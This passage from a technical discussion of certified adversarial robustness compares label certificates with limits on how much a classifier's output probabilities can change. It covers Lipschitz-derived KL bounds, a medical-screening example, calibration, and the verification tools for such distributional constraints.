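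Several methods belong to both groups. The robust likelihood is certified training with a distribution over weights. AD-CERT's first term closely resembles the TRADES penalty, except that a fixed teacher supplies the clean distribution. Randomised smoothing also enforces a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues explain that, for any base network, Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The margin argument then gives the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved.

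### Fixing the label or limiting the distribution

A Lipschitz bound on the scores limits the softmax distribution too. The KL divergence between the clean and perturbed distributions equals the difference between the function ln Σ exp(Fⱼ) at one list of scores and its tangent at the other. The second derivative of this function is at most ½ in any direction, and the scores move by at most L·ε, so

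KL ≤ ½ · ½ · (Lε)² = L²ε²/4.

This holds in either order and at every input, which makes a Lipschitz-bounded network another way to satisfy the stability constraint by construction.

Unlike the label certificate, the limit on how much the distribution can change depends on the scale of the scores. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, a score gap of 0.2 is enough to certify the label. With two labels, the softmax probability is then only 0.55, and the KL divergence can't exceed 0.005. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves the label and its certified radius unchanged but raises the probability to 0.88 and the KL limit to 0.5. Two networks with identical label certificates can therefore give very different guarantees about their probabilities.

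Certifying only the top label can be inadequate when people act on the probabilities. Suppose a screening model gives a patient a 10% chance of having a disease, and the clinic refers everyone above 5%. A perturbation that lowers the probability to 2% leaves the top label, "healthy", unchanged, so a label certificate can be valid while the patient misses the referral. Limiting the total variation distance between the original and perturbed outputs to 0.04 would prevent this, because the probability would stay at 6% or above.

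The limit would also protect calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For any fixed group of patients, the average predicted risk could move at most four percentage points further from the true rate, as long as the perturbations don't change who is ill. The limit can't correct probabilities that were already badly calibrated.

If the clinic knows its threshold in advance, it can more simply define the labels as "refer" and "don't refer" and certify those. Limiting the whole distribution is a stricter requirement, worth imposing mainly when users have different thresholds or when another program combines the probabilities with further evidence.

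Distributional constraints also need no labels. This let virtual adversarial training learn from unlabelled images, and it would let an operator check stability on unlabelled inputs. Certificates from Lipschitz bounds or smoothing also allow this check, because they apply to whatever label the classifier predicts. They need true labels only for measuring certified accuracy.

A third argument is that a probabilistic program can use prior knowledge of the inputs. The Omega program generates plausible people, while a norm ball treats every small change as equally relevant. This difference has narrowed since 2019. One problem set in the 2026 competition puts an image generator in front of a digit classifier, so the perturbation set contains sheared digits instead of arbitrary pixel changes. Another uses boxes around the numerical representations of reworded sentences. Both describe which inputs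 are possible but, unlike a population model, not how likely each one is.

The main objection to limiting changes in the whole distribution is that it also forbids harmless or correct changes. If a perturbation blurs the feature that distinguishes a cat from a fox, a good classifier should become less confident. A strict limit would force it either to keep its old probabilities or to be less confident on the clear image too. This hardly matters for a change of 2/255 per pixel, which removes little information, but it becomes a serious problem at larger radii.

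A distributional constraint also requires choosing a tolerance and a measure, neither of which has a natural value, whereas a label either changes or doesn't. The tools for checking distributional constraints are also less developed, because verifiers are built mainly for linear conditions on scores, such as "cat scores higher than dog". A limit on the probability is also linear in the scores when there are two labels, but with ten it involves the softmax, which is nonlinear. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express nonlinear operations, so entrants could now submit stability constraints as verification problems.
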